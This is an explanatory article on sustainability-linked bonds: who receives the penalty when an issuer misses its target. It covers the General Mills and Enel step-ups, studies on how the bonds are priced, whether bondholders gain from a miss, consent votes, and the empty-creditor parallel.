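# Who receives the penalty when a sustainability-linked borrower misses its target

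## How a sustainability-linked bond works and who is paid when a target is missed

A sustainability-linked bond (SLB) is a bond whose payments depend on whether the issuer meets a stated sustainability target. Companies have issued such bonds since 2018, most often with a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In the usual design, a company that misses its target pays a higher interest rate from then on, and the extra interest goes to the bond's investors. Critics object that these investors are supposed to help get the company to improve, but they earn more if it does not. Some issuers have instead promised to give the money to charities or spend it on carbon offsets. Anyone who tied an AI developer's debt to safety targets would also have to choose who receives the penalty.

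### Bonds, coupons and spreads

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer pays interest on fixed dates and repays the bond's face value on the maturity date. The interest payment is called the coupon and is quoted as a yearly percentage of face value. A bond with a face value of $100 and a coupon of 2.25% pays $2.25 a year, often in two halves. If the holder sells the bond before maturity, the buyer receives the later coupons. An issuer that owes extra interest therefore pays whoever holds the bond at the time, who may not be the original buyer.

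A bond's price changes over time, and a buyer's return depends on the price they pay. Someone who buys the bond described above for $95 still collects $2.25 a year and $100 at maturity, and so earns more than 2.25% a year. That return, counting both the coupons and the repayment, is the yield. The spread is the bond's yield minus the yield of a risk-free bond of the same maturity, and it mainly compensates the holder for the risk that the issuer defaults. Spreads are usually given in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If a risk-free bond yields 1.50% and a company's bond yields 2.25%, the company's spread is 75 basis points.

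### What the sustainability link adds

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond markets, publishes voluntary guidelines that many issuers follow. Its *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024) apply to any bond whose financial or structural terms can change depending on whether the issuer meets sustainability objectives it set in advance. The issuer can spend the money it raises on anything, unlike the issuer of a green bond, which must spend the money on green projects but makes no promise about how the rest of the company will behave.

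An SLB works in a set order:

1. The issuer chooses a performance measure, such as the tonnes of greenhouse gas it emits in a year, and usually a baseline year to compare against.
2. It sets a target, which is the level the measure must reach, and an observation date on which that level counts.
3. After the observation date an outside reviewer, for example an auditor, verifies the result.
4. If the issuer has missed the target, the payments change in the way the bond's terms laid down at issue.

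ICMA treats outside verification as necessary after a bond is issued, but only recommends an outside opinion before issue. It recommends that the change in terms be "commensurate and meaningful" relative to the original bond, and says the most common change is to the coupon. Its guidance on bond characteristics does not give a figure for the penalty or specify who receives it.

A sustainability-linked loan applies the same idea to bank borrowing. The borrower typically pays a market reference rate plus a margin, which rises or falls by a few basis points depending on how the borrower performs against its targets. The lenders receive any increase and lose income from any cut.

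### The General Mills bond of 2021

In October 2021 General Mills (2021), the American food company, announced a ten-year, $500 million SLB that would pay investors more interest if the company missed an emissions target for 2025. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) uses the bond as its example of a typical SLB. The bond pays a coupon of 2.25% a year in two instalments. The target was to cut Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, which come from the company's own operations and from generating the energy it buys, by 21% from their 2020 level. The observation date was 25 May 2025. If General Mills missed the target, the coupon would rise by 25 basis points, to 2.50%, from 14 April 2026.

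The higher rate applies unless General Mills certifies that it met the target. The company must certify this to the trustee, who acts for the bondholders, at least 15 days before the April date.

An extra 0.25% a year on $500 million is $1.25 million a year. Interest would start to build up at the higher rate in April 2026, so holders would receive eleven larger half-yearly coupons, from October 2026 to October 2031. For each $100 of face value, a holder would receive the following:

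| Payments per $100 of face value | Target met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 coupons, April 2022 to April 2026 | $1.125 each | $1.125 each |
| 11 coupons, October 2026 to October 2031 | $1.125 each | $1.25 each |
| Repayment, October 2031 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $122.50 | $123.875 |

The difference is $1.375 per $100 of face value, before discounting for the wait. An investor with $1 million of the bond would collect $13,750 more over five and a half years, and all the holders together would collect $6.875 million more.

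The penalty would have been small for General Mills. The company also had a $1 billion sustainability-linked loan, with a penalty of at most 10 basis points, or $1 million a year. Feldhütter and colleagues add this to the bond penalty and find that missing both targets would have cost $2.25 million a year, about half of one per cent of the company's 2021 interest expenses of $430.9 million.

General Mills appears to have met the target easily. Its *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026) covers the financial year that ended on the bond's observation date, and puts Scope 1 and 2 emissions 55% below the 2020 baseline. These figures give no reason for a step-up, so the coupon should still be 2.25%, provided that the company gave the trustee its certificate in time. The first payment that could reflect a higher coupon is due on 14 October 2026.

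The company met the target through a fall in its Scope 2 emissions, from 461,000 tonnes to 16,000. General Mills calculates these by a "market-based" method, which takes account of renewable energy certificates and power purchase contracts, and it used these to cover nearly all its electricity. Scope 1 emissions rose slightly, from 332,000 tonnes to 339,000, and the energy its plants used hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. Buying certificates is a legitimate way to meet a target defined like this one, but it meant that the holders' extra interest depended on a figure the company could reduce largely through purchasing.

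### The penalties issuers have chosen

Feldhütter and colleagues counted 722 SLBs issued between 2018 and March 2024, worth $273 billion in total. Half of the bonds came from Europe and a third from Asia. Greenhouse gas emissions were the most common measure, used in 410 bonds. Others used renewable energy, the company's rating for environmental and social conduct, or diversity. For example, a subsidiary of the pulp producer Suzano set a target of at least 30% women in leadership roles by 2025.

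The table below sorts the same bonds by penalty. The last column lists who ends up with more money if the issuer misses its target, as inferred from each bond's design.

| Penalty | Bonds | Value ($ billion) | Who gains from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon step-up | 427 | 198.3 | Holders |
| One-off cash payment or higher redemption price | 86 | 29.1 | Holders |
| Coupon step-up/step-down | 68 | 16.9 | Holders |
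| Donation or carbon offset | 62 | 11.3 | A charity or a seller of offsets |
| Coupon step-down only | 8 | 0.5 | Holders |
| Complex | 33 | 7.7 | Depends on the terms |
| Missing information | 36 | 7.9 | Unknown |

The categories add up to 720, two short of the full sample. The counts stop in early March 2024, and bonds issued since then may have changed the proportions.

The eight pure step-downs lower the coupon when the issuer meets its target, so the holder still receives more after a miss than after a success, as with a step-up. Suppose General Mills had promised 2.50% from April 2026, with a cut of 25 basis points for meeting its target. Every payment would have matched the bond it actually sold, whether or not it met the target. For this reason, Feldhütter and colleagues treat the two designs as versions of one another in their pricing model. The designs differ in which coupon the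 parties regard as normal, and perhaps in the price at which the bond first sells.

In 589 bonds, or 82% of the sample, holders receive more if the issuer misses its target than if it meets it. This count includes step-downs. Third-party penalties account for about 9% of the bonds but only 4% of the value, because the bonds that carry them tend to be small, averaging about $180 million compared with about $460 million for bonds with a plain step-up. Issuers have chosen donations for various reasons, some unrelated to investors' incentives.

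Of the 427 plain step-ups, 220 were 25 basis points, the same as General Mills's. Another 120 were smaller and 76 were larger, with no figure for the rest. The companies that shared the 25-point figure have very different debts and costs of cutting emissions, so it looks more like a market convention than an amount calculated to change an issuer's behaviour.

### Enel's step-up in 2024

The largest case so far in which bondholders collected a penalty is Enel, the Italian energy company, which was also the largest corporate issuer of SLBs. In April 2024, Enel published figures confirming that it had missed its 2023 target for direct emissions per unit of electricity generated. The miss raised the coupon by 25 basis points on ten bonds, roughly a third of the company's SLBs by value, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

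The affected investors held five euro bonds worth €5.75 billion and dollar notes worth $4.75 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. An extra 0.25% on those amounts is about €14 million and $12 million a year, which agrees with Feldhütter and colleagues' total of €25 million. The euro bonds were issued when interest rates were very low and had coupons between zero and 0.5%, so the missed target raised the lowest coupon from zero to 0.25%.

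Enel's bank borrowing carried the same target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the miss would also raise the rate on a €13.5 billion credit facility, the largest sustainability-linked loan on record, though by only 5 basis points. Even if Enel drew the whole facility, the increase would cost it less than €7 million a year, and the money would go to the lending banks.

Like General Mills, Enel stood to lose little relative to its size. Feldhütter and colleagues put the bond penalty at 0.44% of the company's interest expenses. IEEFA, an energy finance research institute, put it at 1%, presumably because it defined those expenses more narrowly. The full cost depends on how long the bonds stay outstanding. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* gives a maximum of about €96 million over the bonds' lives.

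GlobalCapital blamed the miss on the Italian and Spanish governments, which feared energy shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and made power companies run coal plants harder and for longer than planned. If that account is right, Enel's managers had limited control over the result and its bondholders had none. Enel still owed the extra coupon. ICMA's guidelines let issuers write exceptions into their bonds for extreme events, including drastic changes in regulation, but GlobalCapital noted that Enel had not tried to avoid the payment.

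Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research body, called the payment good for the market because it showed that targets could be ambitious and that the step-up could protect investors. But an investor quoted by IPE worried that such events might weaken issuers' motivation to perform.

### What the issuer loses and who gains it

A penalty has a payer and a recipient, and a bond's terms can settle the two separately. Leaving taxes and fees aside, the amounts must balance:

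L = H + T

L is what the issuer loses by missing its target, H is what the bondholders gain and T is what third parties gain. In the General Mills bond, L and H would both have been $1.25 million a year, and T would have been zero. If the company had promised the same sum to a charity instead, L would have stayed at $1.25 million, H would have been zero and T would have been $1.25 million. A bond could also split the money equally between the bondholders and a charity.

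The issuer's incentive depends on L. A company that can reach its target for less than L has a financial reason to do so, whoever would otherwise receive the money. The exception is an issuer that values the recipient's gain, as it might with a charity it already supports. In the penalty itself, the holders' financial interest depends on H. The value of H to them also depends on the price they paid and on what a miss reveals about the company's health.

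A step-up sets both L and H with a single number, which links two complaints about SLBs that have different remedies. Feldhütter and colleagues judge present penalties too small to affect companies like General Mills materially, which is a complaint about L, while the objection that holders profit from failure concerns H. Raising the General Mills step-up from 25 basis points to 100 would go some way towards meeting the first complaint, since a miss would cost the company $5 million a year. But the holders would receive that $5 million, four times as much as at 25 basis points.

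## What bondholders gain when an issuer misses its target

The objection that holders profit from failure has four steps:

1. When the issuer misses its target, the holders receive more money.
2. The miss does not cost them a matching amount.
3. The holders are therefore better off if the issuer fails.
4. They therefore prefer that it fails.

The first step is true of any penalty paid to bondholders, which covers about four-fifths of the market. The other three depend on what the holder paid for the bond, how else a miss affects the bond's value, and how much the holder cares about the target. The bond's terms don't determine any of these.

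### Who makes the criticism

*Sustainability-linked Finance*, by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, makes the criticism of loans as well as bonds, under the heading "Misalignment of investor incentives". It adds that receiving the penalty would embarrass anyone who openly claims to be doing good by lending this way. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute's slides for its *NZAOA sustainability-linked bond workshop* (2023) quote a similar remark from the Financial Times, that step-ups can look bad for investors who buy SLBs partly to meet green financing targets.

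According to IPE (2025), many responsible investors have stayed away from SLBs because they do not want to benefit when a company fails on sustainability. Companies that chose donations or carbon offsets often told Feldhütter and colleagues that rewarding investors for failure would give them the wrong incentives.

Other investors avoid SLBs for different reasons. Global Trading's *ESG benefits fall short of investors’ expectations* reports that the asset manager Nuveen turned down two of them, from a US high-yield company and an Indian cement maker, because it thought the issuers had too much freedom in spending the money and the penalties were too weak. Nuveen objected to how little the issuers would lose, so paying the penalty to a charity instead of the bondholders would not have helped.

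The concern that receiving the penalty would embarrass bondholders is also different from the concern that it gives them a reason to want the issuer to fail. An investor who dreads a headline about profiting from pollution has a reason to hope the issuer succeeds, so the second concern applies best to holders who would take the money without discomfort.

### Paying for the chance of a step-up

An SLB with a step-up is an ordinary bond plus a chance of extra payments. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute treats that chance as an option that the issuer sells to the investor. An investor who may receive a higher coupon later should accept a lower one today. The price is fair if the income the investor gives up equals the expected value of the extra payments.

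On a bond with the General Mills terms, a miss is worth $1.375 per $100 of face value. If investors put the chance of a miss at 30%, a fair price, ignoring discounting, includes 0.30 × $1.375, or about $0.41, for the step-up. The holder then gains a net $0.96 if the issuer misses and loses the $0.41 if it meets the target. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both $0.29, so they cancel out on average.

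An investor who pays a fair price therefore cannot expect to profit from the step-up. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks SLBs hand investors free money, but it does not remove the incentive. Once the investor has bought the bond, the $0.41 is gone whatever happens, and a miss leaves them $1.375 better off than a success would. The same holds for any payment X and any probability p:

Gain after a miss = X − pX

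Loss after a success = pX

Difference between the two = X

A higher chance of a miss makes the bond more expensive without changing the difference.

Investors gain if they own the bond while a miss becomes more likely. If the chance of a miss rises from 30% to 60%, the fair price of the step-up rises by $0.41, and the holder can sell the bond with that increase included in its price before the issuer has paid any extra interest. Someone who buys after the company confirms the miss pays full price for the higher coupons.

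Prices can lag behind the news. In November 2023, the institute listed as likely misses all ten of the Enel bonds whose coupons later stepped up. A month earlier, those bonds had traded level with the company's other bonds, and sometimes below them, according to GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* (2024). Anyone who bought them then paid little or nothing for a step-up that was already probable. Josephine Richardson of the institute told IPE that some investors notice a miss only when Bloomberg updates its data, some time after the issuer announces it.

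The option view also leads the institute to recommend larger penalties. It has proposed a standard "greenback" SLB, with a 50% chance of a miss and a step-up worth $1 per $100 at issue. At those odds, the payment after a miss would have to be worth about $2 for $1 to be a fair price. Holders would also gain more from a miss, as they would with any larger step-up.

### Whether investors pay a fair price

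Researchers disagree about whether investors pay a fair price for the step-up. Feldhütter and colleagues studied 75 SLBs using daily market prices from April 2020 to March 2024. For each SLB, they took two ordinary bonds from the same company in the same currency, usually one that matured earlier and one later. From these they estimated what an ordinary bond with the SLB's maturity would have cost on the same day.

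The 51 sustainability-linked bonds in the sample that pay their holders after a missed target traded at $91.51 on average, $0.58 above the estimated price of an ordinary bond. The possible penalties added up to about $1.04, so investors paid a premium of a little over half the maximum they could receive.

Half the maximum penalty is a fair price only if the issuer has about a one in two chance of missing its target. Feldhütter and colleagues estimated from issuers' past results that companies would miss 39% of the time on average if they carried on as before, and 14% if they tried harder after issuing the bond. At those odds, $1.04 of penalties is worth between $0.15 and $0.41 before discounting. Investors seem to have paid more than the expected payment but less than the maximum. The researchers attribute the excess to a small premium for the sustainability label and to the step-up's value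 as a hedge.

Investors may have paid more for the SLBs simply because they were easier to sell. The SLBs were about five years younger than the ordinary bonds and traded more often. When Feldhütter and colleagues allowed for these differences, the average premium fell from $0.58 to −$0.01, with a standard error of $0.15. On that estimate, investors paid nothing for the step-up, so they stood to gain if the issuer missed its target and lose nothing if it succeeded. GlobalCapital similarly calls the step-up "a free hit" that investors accept but will not pay for.

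Two other groups found that the bonds were overpriced when first sold. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, paired 102 SLBs with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. The SLBs yielded 29.2 basis points less on average, while the average step-up was only 26.6 points and would start years later. An issuer could therefore miss its target, pay the penalty and still save money, which Kölbel and Lambillon call a "free lunch". In a later version of the paper, they put the average saving at $7.1 million and the average penalty at $4.1 million.

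*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) calculates two limits for each bond's issue price. The lower limit is the bond's value if the issuer is certain to meet the target, and the upper limit is its value if the issuer is certain to miss. A price between the limits may be fair, depending on how likely the issuer is to miss, but a price above the upper limit is too high whatever the likelihood. In the paper's 2024 revision, 36% of SLBs were priced above the upper limit.

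| Study | Bonds | Price used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 75, up to March 2024 | Daily market price | Same issuer's ordinary bonds on the same day | Premium below the total penalty |
| Kölbel and Lambillon | 102 pairs, up to December 2021 | Yield at issue | One ordinary bond from the same issuer, often sold much earlier | Issuer's saving exceeds the penalty |
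| Berrada and colleagues | 336, up to February 2022 | Price at issue | Yields of bonds with the same rating and industry | 36% overpriced |

The choice of comparison bonds explains much of the disagreement. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that Kölbel and Lambillon's SLBs came to market an average of 528 days after the matched ordinary bonds. The average ordinary bond dated from March 2020, when Covid had shaken markets, and the average SLB from the much calmer September 2021. Part of the SLBs' lower yield may reflect better market conditions.

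Berrada and colleagues' comparison has a different weakness, because companies with the same rating and industry can pay quite different yields. An error of 20 basis points in the comparison yield moves the price of a seven-year bond by more than $1, which is about the distance between the two limits for a typical SLB. Errors of that size would put many fairly priced bonds outside the limits. But they would not easily explain the group's finding that overpriced SLBs lost about 0.5% relative to others in the 20 days after issue, so some buyers probably did overpay at first. Berrada and colleagues find that the market largely corrected this overpricing within those 20 days, so their result is compatible with fair prices in later trading.

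Newer work has not settled the matter. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, in *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined the issue spreads of 561 SLBs sold between 2019 and 2025. Bonds with a step-up had lower spreads than comparable bonds without one, but the size of the step-up had no consistent effect. Kölbel and Lambillon also found, in the later version of their paper, that size does not matter, whereas Feldhütter and colleagues found that the price premium rose roughly one for one with the penalty. If size does not affect the price, investors are not valuing the option in the way the fair-price calculation assumes.

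Long and colleagues report a far larger estimate in a second paper on largely the same bonds, *Beyond Green Claims* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq). They combine penalty clauses, outside checks and reporting duties into one measure of how enforceable a bond's commitments are. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure is associated with spreads that are 70 to 75 basis points lower. The average step-up in their other paper was only 13 basis points, so the payments themselves cannot be worth that much to holders. I would not use the 70-to-75-point estimate to draw any conclusion about the price of a step-up.

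Kim (2025), in *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds*, finds that SLBs bring American issuers larger financial benefits than green bonds do. Fair pricing would explain some of that difference, since only SLB holders may receive extra coupons.

The dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to buy, but a holder is better off after a miss either way. An investor who paid $1.50 for the chance of receiving $1.375 would lose $0.125 if the issuer missed its target and $1.50 if it met the target, so the miss would leave them $1.375 better off.

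### How far the spread must rise to cancel the step-up

SLB holders may lose money overall when an issuer misses its target, even though they receive extra coupons. A missed target may be a sign of trouble at the company. If investors then demand a higher spread, the bond's price falls, and the fall may be larger than the value of the extra coupons. Holders therefore do not necessarily want the issuer to miss, but the second step of the criticism assumes they have nothing to lose.

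When a bond trades at face value, a 25-basis-point rise in its spread cancels a 25-basis-point step-up if the rise lasts for the rest of the bond's life. For example, a bond with a 2.25% coupon is worth $100 when investors require a yield of 2.25%. If the coupon steps up to 2.50% and the required yield also rises to 2.50%, the bond is still worth $100.

The table applies this to a bond with five and a half years left until maturity, the same as the General Mills bond when its higher rate would have begun. It assumes a starting yield of 2.25% and no change in risk-free rates.

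| Rise in spread after a miss | Price of an ordinary bond | Price with a 25-point step-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $101.29 |
| 10 basis points | $99.49 | $100.77 |
| 25 basis points | $98.72 | $100.00 |
| 50 basis points | $97.46 | $98.73 |

The break-even point varies slightly with the bond's terms. For a zero-coupon bond with three years left and a yield of 3.5%, it is about 27 basis points. If the spread rises on the observation date but the higher coupon starts almost a year later, as in the General Mills bond, the break-even point is about 21 basis points.

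Investors who hold the bond to maturity can ignore its market price, but they still bear the risk of default. Feldhütter and colleagues assume that holders recover about 35% of their money when a company defaults. On that assumption, a rise in default risk of about 0.4 percentage points a year would cancel out a 25-basis-point step-up.

### The step-up as a hedge

The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute defends the step-up as "just a hedge that SLBs offer to investors," in Richardson's words to IPE. Its slides cite 2021 research by Aslan and colleagues that links sustainability performance to the probability of default. If a missed target widens the company's spread, the higher coupon should help its SLB hold value better than its ordinary bonds. The institute adds that sustainability funds may sell the bonds of a company that falls behind, which would push prices down even if its finances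 were sound.

GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* (2023) compares the step-up to an older kind of bond, whose coupon rose if a takeover led to a downgrade to junk. Nobody bought those bonds hoping for the downgrade. The comparison is fair but limited, because a downgrade to junk is bad news about the company's ability to repay, and a missed emissions target need not be. Those older step-ups were also typically 125 basis points, five times the usual SLB penalty, and investors accepted lower spreads in return for them.

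Enel's miss in 2024 is the best single test of whether a miss hurts bondholders, because the company had bonds with and without the step-up. GlobalCapital reports that the step-up bonds rose in price while Enel's other bonds "hardly budged". The other bonds should have fallen if the miss had damaged Enel's credit. They could have lost some value earlier, since analysts had expected the miss for months, and Enel is only one large company. Even so, holders of the step-up bonds appear to have received the extra payment without the loss it was meant to cover.

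Evidence from a larger group of bonds is harder to interpret. Long and colleagues found that SLB spreads reacted little, and unevenly, when issuers reported poor progress. Investors may have ignored the news, or the fear of default and the prospect of a higher coupon may have cancelled out, which would mean the hedge was working. Telling these apart would require checking how the same companies' ordinary bonds reacted, as GlobalCapital did for Enel.

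Feldhütter and colleagues looked for signs of hedging in the price of the step-up. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so investors who regard a step-up as insurance should pay more than its expected value. On average, investors paid between $0.22 and $0.42 more per $100 of face value, depending on the assumed chance of a miss, though the smallest estimate was not statistically significant. For bonds with only emissions targets, the estimates ranged from $0.15 above expected value to $0.03 below it, and none was significant. The overall result came mainly from bonds with other targets, such as those for packaging, water use and patients' access to medicines.

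I think this is weak support for the institute's defence. The calculation uses the $0.58 premium, which is not adjusted for easier trading. If easier trading explains the premium, bondholders may not be paying for insurance at all. The pricing model also holds each company's default risk constant when it values the step-up, so it cannot be used to test whether companies that miss their targets become riskier borrowers.

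The step-up is all or nothing, while the credit damage from a missed target is likely to grow with the size of the miss. Enel's target was 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and it reached 160. If it had reached 149, the extra gram would have made almost no difference to its ability to repay, but holders would still have received the whole step-up. A holder could therefore gain almost the full step-up from a narrow miss, but lose overall if the company's entire transition plan collapsed.

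### Holders who care about the target

The last step of the criticism assumes that holders want whatever makes them richer. Some also want the target met for its own sake. Putting the pieces together, a holder's net gain from a miss is:

H − C − V

A bondholder prefers that the issuer miss its target only if the extra payments to that holder are worth more than the loss from any rise in the spread plus the amount the holder would give up to see the target met.

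V does not have to be large for an investor to prefer that the issuer meets its target. An investor with $1 million of the General Mills bond would have received $13,750 after a miss. By Feldhütter and colleagues' figures, meeting the target meant cutting annual emissions by about 160,000 tonnes from the 2020 level. Assuming the alternative was no cut at all, the investor would have preferred success if they valued one year's reduction at more than about 9 cents a tonne. This threshold is low because the investor receives only their own share of the penalty but can care about the whole reduction. For an investor with $50 million of the bond, the threshold would be about $4 a tonne.

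Narrow misses also change this result. If the company fell short by only 1,000 tonnes, the investor with $1 million would have to value each tonne at $13.75 to prefer that it meet its target. Many bondholders are also fund managers investing other people's money, who may personally want lower emissions but still have a duty to put clients' returns first.

The criticism that bondholders profit from failure affects who owns the bonds, because investors who avoid SLBs for that reason leave them to investors who mind less. According to GlobalCapital, Ulf Erlandsson, the head of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, thinks the market needs more investors who estimate the chance of a miss and trade on it, as a hedge fund would. GlobalCapital doubts that sustainable investors want to make money that way. If the market attracts the investors Erlandsson wants, more SLBs will belong to people who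 bought them because they expected the issuer to miss its target.

Some investors who welcome the payments also care whether the issuer meets its target. In Sustainable Investor's *missed targets show a debt market in transition*, Michaël Soued, a portfolio manager at Ostrum Asset Management, said recent misses had created opportunities for investors who want both returns and a way to hold companies to account. He also expected distrust to keep shrinking the market in the short term. Issuance in the last quarter of 2025 was 60.9% lower than a year earlier.

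## Whether bondholders can cause or tolerate a failure

A bondholder who wants the issuer to miss its target may have no way to act on that preference. Critics of sustainability-linked bonds tend to conflate four kinds of behaviour that require very different amounts of power.

| What the holder does | What it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes a miss | Owning the bond | Any holder, including a trader who bought in the hope of a miss |
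| Declines to help prevent a miss | Influence that would have helped | A large investor who talks to management, or a lending bank |
| Refuses a change of terms that would spare the issuer the penalty | A large enough share of the votes | A big holder, a group of holders, or the banks in a loan |
| Works to bring a miss about | Control over the company's operations, or over how the target is set or measured | Hardly any bondholder; possibly a bank negotiating a loan's targets |

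### Welcoming a miss and betting on one

Bondholders can profit from a miss without having any influence over it. In 2024 L&Q, a British housing association, missed a target on $400 million of bonds, and the coupon rose from 2% to 2.125%. The news pushed up the price of those bonds relative to L&Q's other debt, according to Energy Connects' *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed*.

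Some people welcome misses as a sign that targets are ambitious. Josephine Richardson did so after Enel missed a target, and GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets* welcomes misses more generally. An investor could agree and still hope that each company they lend to meets its targets.

A trader may go further and buy a bond because a miss looks likely. Six months before Enel confirmed its miss, The Star's *More ESG bond-risk trigger events likely* (2023) reported that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute considered Enel "highly unlikely" to meet its target. Anyone could trade on that forecast, but buying the bonds did not cause Enel to burn more coal.

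The issuer is on the other side of this bet and can influence the result, which GlobalCapital compares to "betting against the house". A company close to missing its target can spend more on cutting emissions or, where the target allows it, buy renewable energy certificates, as General Mills did. *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that some SLBs also let the issuer redeem them before the step-up begins, although investors disapprove of issuers that do so.

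### Declining to help

Large bond investors often talk to the companies they lend to. If a fund manager could persuade a company to close a coal plant sooner, keeping quiet to collect a step-up would do harm, but only as much as speaking up would have done good.

GlobalCapital thinks investors would usually have very little influence over whether a company meets its target. In its view, companies decide whether to replace polluting technology for strategic reasons such as cost, competition and regulation, and neither a step-up nor the chance to sell an SLB comes close to determining their choice. Investors with so little influence could not push a company into missing its target either.

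This defence is awkward for people who promote SLBs as a way for investors to press companies to change. If bondholders can persuade a company to cut its emissions, it matters whether a payment for failure makes them less inclined to try.

### Voting on a change of terms

An issuer that wants to change a bond's terms after selling it usually has to ask the holders to vote on the change, a process called a consent solicitation. Clifford Chance's *Developments in bondholder consent solicitations for German law governed bonds* (2025) describes a German statute that applies only if the bond's terms opt in to it. Under that statute, a resolution passed by the required majority binds every holder, including those who voted against it or did not vote. Freshfields' *From brown to green* adds that each series of bonds needs its own meeting, and that issuers commonly pay holders a fee when they ask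 for a change.

The rules on turnout and majorities determine how large a holding can block a change. Suppose the holders of half the bonds must take part and three-quarters of the votes cast must be in favour. If exactly half take part, investors with just over an eighth of the bonds can defeat the proposal. On a $500 million bond, that is a little over $62.5 million, which a single large fund might own. Hundreds of small investors with the same total would all have to vote against the proposal without anyone organising them.

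An SLB issuer might want a bondholder vote if later events made its target impractical. Latham & Watkins gives the example of a utility that planned to cut its emissions over seven years by moving to renewable energy and hydrogen, but then had to spend the money on securing natural gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The utility could ask bondholders for more time, as long as the bond did not mature first.

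The holders would have good reason to ask for payment before agreeing to drop the step-up. On the General Mills terms, it is worth p × $1.375 per $100 of face value before discounting, where p is the chance of a miss. For comparison, Arada Sukuk's *Results of Consent Solicitation*, from September 2026, announced a fee of $5.50 per $1,000, or $0.55 per $100, for holders who had agreed to a change in its Islamic-finance certificates that was unrelated to sustainability. A fee of that size would compensate General Mills's bondholders only if the chance of a miss were 40% or less. Once a miss was certain, they would want the full $1.375, and the issuer would save nothing by paying for their consent.

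Lewis and Walsh (2022), in *SLB market considers KPI flex*, reported support for compensating bondholders when targets change. Ulf Erlandsson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute wanted to work out a fair amount by pricing the step-up as an option. Another proposal was to compensate them by automatically writing any tougher target the company adopts into its existing bonds. Bankers said at least one American company had done this.

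An investor who cares about emissions might refuse a waiver without wanting the company to fail, because an easier target gives the company less reason to cut emissions. Rhys Petheram of Jupiter Asset Management told Lewis and Walsh that he would accept adjustments "as long as it goes both ways". The target would then also have to become stricter when a company made it easier to meet by selling a polluting business.

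Bondholders can do harm by refusing to correct a target that no longer makes sense. Suppose a company buys a large competitor and its total emissions double. If the target ignores the purchase, the company will owe the penalty however much it cuts, so the penalty gives it no reason to cut emissions. Correcting the target would restore that incentive, and a bondholder who blocked the correction to collect the penalty would make the bond less effective at encouraging emissions cuts.

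This problem may be largely hypothetical for SLBs. As of May 2023, Latham & Watkins had not seen any issuer ask bondholders to change a sustainability target, and no such request appears to have come to light since.

Many issuers have avoided the need for a vote by reserving the right to adjust their targets. ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles Related Questions* (2023) explains that the bond's legal terms must include this right from the start. It lists better data, acquisitions and disposals among the possible grounds for recalculation. It also recommends that an outside reviewer confirm the new target is at least as ambitious as the old one.

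Accor, Enel, Siemens and the operator of Rome's airports all had clauses of this kind by 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Creditors Lose Some Rights as ESG Bond Market Allows Legal Tweak*. Accor could recalculate its targets if it judged that the change would not harm bondholders and if an external verifier approved. Reorg (2023) found that European SLBs in the first half of 2023 continued to let issuers respond to acquisitions, policy changes and similar events without expressly requiring bondholder consent. Where such a clause applies, bondholders do not get a vote on the change. The clause does not always save the issuer from a penalty, however. Accor has since missed an emissions target and triggered a payment to investors, as Sustainable Investor reports.

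### Banks and loan targets

Banks have more control over a loan's targets than bondholders have over a bond's. Arthur Krebbers of NatWest Markets told Lewis and Walsh that banks negotiate the targets with the borrower, and that companies often come back to ask for adjustments. The Loan Market Association, a trade body, publishes template terms that many lenders use. Its latest revision, described in Mondaq's *LMA Updates Draft Provisions For Sustainability-linked Loans*, lets the parties wait until the loan is under way to agree targets for later years. Depending on the contract, a majority of the lenders or all of them must approve these targets. If the lenders and borrower cannot agree, the terms may allow the lenders to remove the loan's sustainability-linked label.

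A bank could therefore hold out for a target it expects the borrower to miss, but it would gain little. Enel's miss was worth less than €7 million a year to its whole group of banks. A bank that set out to make a client fail would also risk losing the client's other business. I expect banks to err towards targets that are too easy.

### Creditors who gain from default

The best-documented parallel involves lenders who insure themselves against default with credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if a named company defaults. In 2008 the legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black warned that a lender with enough of this insurance might prefer the company to go bankrupt. Such lenders became known as "empty creditors" because they keep a creditor's legal rights but no longer have a financial interest in the company's survival.

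In *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, Bolton and Oehmke (2010) model a company that borrows for a project producing cash at two dates. If the company fails to repay at the first date, it may lack the cash, or it may be withholding it, since the lender cannot prove in court how much the project produced. The lender can agree to accept less or force the company into liquidation, which destroys part of the project's value. A credit default swap on the debt pays out only if the two sides fail to reach a deal.

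In an invented example of how the model works, the lender gets $40 from liquidation and could get at most $70 from a deal that keeps the company going.

| Swap payout | Lender's total from liquidation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | The lender accepts any deal worth more than $40 |
| $25 | $65 | The lender holds out for more than $65, but a deal is still possible |
| $50 | $90 | No deal is good enough, and the company goes into liquidation |

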